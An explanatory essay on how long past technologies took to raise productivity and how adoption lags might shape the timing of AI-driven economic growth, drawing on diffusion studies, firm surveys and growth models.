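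Computers spread faster. Crafts, using other economists' estimates, shows that computers, software and telecoms equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. That period includes 1987, when the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The contribution of these technologies rose to 1.8 points a year between 1996 and 2001.

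| Technology | Starting point | Largest measured gain | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1850–1870 | 80 to 100 years |
| Electricity in factories | First commercial power stations, 1882 | 1919–1929 | about 40 years |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1996–2001 | about 25 years |

The delays depend on when we start counting. Starting from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s adds about 20 years to the last row. Similarly, AI is four years old if we count from ChatGPT and 14 if we count from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. Either way, it is younger than any of these technologies were when they had their largest effect. The lack of a clear AI boom in productivity statistics is therefore weak evidence about how large its effect will eventually be.

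### The S-shaped curve

Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, described this pattern with a logistic curve for American farmers who switched to higher-yielding hybrid seed:

share using it = ceiling / (1 + e^(−slope × (time − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half its ceiling. With a slope of 1, adoption takes four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes eight.

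In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) found that profitability explained most of the regional differences in the adoption of hybrid corn. Seed companies had to breed a separate hybrid for each growing area, and they started where they could sell the most seed. Parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, but parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20 percent everywhere, so farmers on good land gained more corn per acre and switched faster. On the dry western edge of the Corn Belt, hybrids often weren't profitable, and adoption levelled off at 30 to 60 percent.

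Early figures reveal little about the ceiling. Both curves below start at 1 percent with a slope of 1.

| Year | Share if the ceiling is 100% | Share if the ceiling is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 36% | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | 28% |
| 8 | 97% | 30% |

The slope also lets us compare how fast technologies spread. A logistic curve drawn through steam's shares of British industrial power in 1760 and 1870 implies that steam took about 90 years to go from 12 to 88 percent. Electric motors in American factories took about 28 years by the same method, and hybrid corn in Iowa took about four. A farmer could switch to hybrid corn just by buying different seed, while a factory owner had to put up a new building to switch to electric motors.

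### How long technologies took to reach each country

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses data spanning two centuries to estimate how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use grew afterward. Use rises steeply soon after a technology arrives and more gradually later. If a country's curve is still steep when the American curve has flattened, the technology probably reached that country later. Differences in income and in the overall amount of use shift the curve up or down but don't change its curvature in the same way.

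For steam and motor ships, the 2008 version of Comin and Hobijn's paper gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American lag was 25 years. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two thirds of the combinations of country and technology with enough data. It takes the normal shape of the adoption curve from American data, and that shape fits some countries badly.

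Newer technologies reached countries sooner after their invention. The average lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented a decade later, and this trend was about the same before and after 1950. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries studied, but personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend can't continue in a straight line, because a 15-year lag would shrink to zero for technologies invented 35 years later.

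*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extends the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. It finds that the lag averages 41 years overall, but fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Developing economies still use the technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

The average of 45 years is a poor forecast for AI in rich countries because it gives heavy weight to old technologies and to countries far from where those technologies originated. But a short lag shows only that a technology arrived early, and productivity gains can take much longer. American factories had electric motors for more than three decades before their productivity rose sharply.

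### Computers that help design computers

Computers have helped engineers design better computers since the 1970s, which makes chip design an early example of a research feedback loop. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Someone who placed one transistor a minute would finish the 4004 in a working week and the H100 after about 670,000 years of full-time work. Much of a chip is repeated blocks that a person could copy, but nobody could design a modern chip without software.

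Software first took over drawing and simulating circuits. From the late 1980s, engineers could describe what a circuit should do and let software choose and connect the components. The 2001 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, an industry forecast, estimated that a typical low-power chip cost about $15 million to design and would have cost about $342 million without the advances in design tools since 1993.

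By that estimate, better software cut the cost by 96 percent, or 23-fold, over eight years. Chip density that doubles every two years rises 16-fold in the same period, so software saved work only slightly faster than denser chips created it. Companies used most of the savings to design more complicated chips, and their engineers spent more of their time on other tasks, such as checking that a design worked.

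Transistor density kept doubling about every two years, while the number of researchers doubled about every ten. Besides design work, smaller transistors required new materials, better machines for printing circuits and more expensive factories. Software could speed up much of this other work only a little.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one, growth explodes once machines take over 20 percent of the tasks people do in chip research. Design software probably took over more than that after 1971, but progress never exploded. The simplest explanation is that σ is below one, so the remaining human tasks limited progress.

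The history also affects the estimate that r, the returns to research, is 5 for chips. That estimate counts only human researchers, although computers did part of the work. Suppose computers did half the work throughout, with σ at one, and their research capacity doubled whenever chip density did. Each time the number of human researchers doubled, density doubled five times, so total research effort doubled ½ × 1 + ½ × 5, or three times. The true r would then be 5 / 3, or about 1.7, which is still high enough for progress to accelerate if machines took over the rest of the research.

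### Trying AI and reorganising work around it

AI has reached individual users quickly. In October 2025, less than three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI said that 800 million people used it every week, about a tenth of the world's population. They could use it on a phone or computer they already had, without new wiring or buildings.

Firms have also adopted AI quickly, but with little effect so far. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The share ranged from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States, according to American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

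More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly themselves, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, or about 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Even if AI made that work twice as fast, it would save them only 1.5 hours a week. An effect of that size is easy to miss in a firm's results, so "no effect" may include some small gains.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The expected productivity gain is less than half a percent a year, far too small to cause fast growth. But the researchers collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, so the answers don't reflect most of 2026's progress in AI agents.

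Trying a tool is very different from reorganising work around it. Griliches noticed the same gap among Iowa's farmers, who planted only a small part of their land with hybrid seed the first time. In the survey of executives, the most common use of AI was generating text, reported by 41 percent of firms. A law firm that gives its lawyers a chatbot resembles a factory that replaced its steam engine but kept the shafts. If AI reviewed every contract and lawyers saw only the doubtful clauses, the firm would also have to change how it checks work, trains junior staff and charges clients.

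The number of people using a technology can level off while its effect on output is still growing. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when the data include how intensively people use them.

### Decades or years

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the slower adoption of those products by people and organisations. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They expect caution and regulation to keep adoption slow where errors are dangerous, even if AI becomes much more capable.

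They also object to measuring adoption by counting users. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The later survey of executives fits this pattern.

One reply is that AI could do much of the work of adoption itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that future AI agents would join a company much like remote employees. They would use its existing software and documents, so the company would not have to redesign everything first. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a capable AI might rewrite a company's software, draft new procedures and train its staff.

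How much time this saves depends on how much of the process AI can't speed up. Suppose adoption would normally take 20 years, with 12 years of work that AI can speed up and 8 years of waiting for equipment to wear out, regulators to decide and managers to gain confidence. If AI made that work ten times as fast, adoption would take 9.2 years, far less than electricity took. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't reduce it below 8 years.

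The other reply is that AI companies can adopt their own systems almost at once. The share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits to over 80 percent in 16 months. If the share started at 3 percent and followed a logistic curve, it would take about 13 months to go from 12 to 88 percent, compared with about four years for hybrid corn in Iowa and 28 years for electric motors. Writing code is an unusually easy case, since the company builds the tool, employs its users and can test the results quickly, but coding is also a large part of AI research.

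Adoption could be slow in hospitals and factories and still be very fast in AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that adoption will be slow in the wider economy over the next few years, particularly where work is physical or regulated. The record of past technologies is much weaker evidence about an AI that can do a whole job, because people always had to reorganise the work themselves to use those technologies.

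### What an adoption lag does to the models' dates

Few of the growth models include an explicit adoption lag, and some include one only indirectly.

| Model | How it treats adoption |
|---|---|
| Hanson (2001) | New machines are productive as soon as firms buy them |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | The modeller sets the pace of automation, including any delay |
| Jones and Tonetti | The pace comes from tasks machines actually took over since 1950, so past lags are already included |
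| Davidson's takeoff model | AI does a task as soon as firms could profitably introduce it within a year |
| *GATE* | Rapid investment costs more, which delays new equipment |
| Models of software research with fixed chips | AI research adopts new systems at once, and the wider economy plays no part |
| Anthropic Institute scenarios | The modeller sets the share of suitable work that people give to AI |

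Adding a longer lag to the Jones and Tonetti model would partly count the same delay twice. In Davidson's model, a longer lag would mainly delay growth in output, because Davidson expects AI research to adopt AI quickly.

In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent by 2030. If the share doubled only every 28 months, as in the modest scenario, it would reach 30 percent in late 2036. Spreading the extreme scenario's 32 percent gain in output over those ten years would add less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, instead of about 8. Slower adoption therefore lowers peak growth as well as delaying it.

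A delay matters more when it is part of the feedback loop, as when output pays for more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* reports that delays of a few years in increasing the number of AI workers reduce predicted growth only slightly. A simple calculation gives a larger effect. Suppose machines make up the whole workforce, and without delays the economy would grow at a continuous rate of 30 percent a year. If investment takes effect gradually, with an average delay of D years, the growth rate g is given by

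g × (1 + g × D) = 0.30

| Average delay | Growth rate (continuous) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2.3 years |
| 1 year | 24% | 2.9 years |
| 3 years | 19% | 3.6 years |
| 10 years | 13% | 5.3 years |

Even a ten-year delay leaves growth several times as fast as today's. In models with hyperbolic growth, a fixed minimum delay in every round would prevent output from becoming infinite at a finite date, for the reason Ord gives for AI training. The delay wouldn't change the threshold for acceleration, which depends on how much each round adds to the next, not on how long a round takes.
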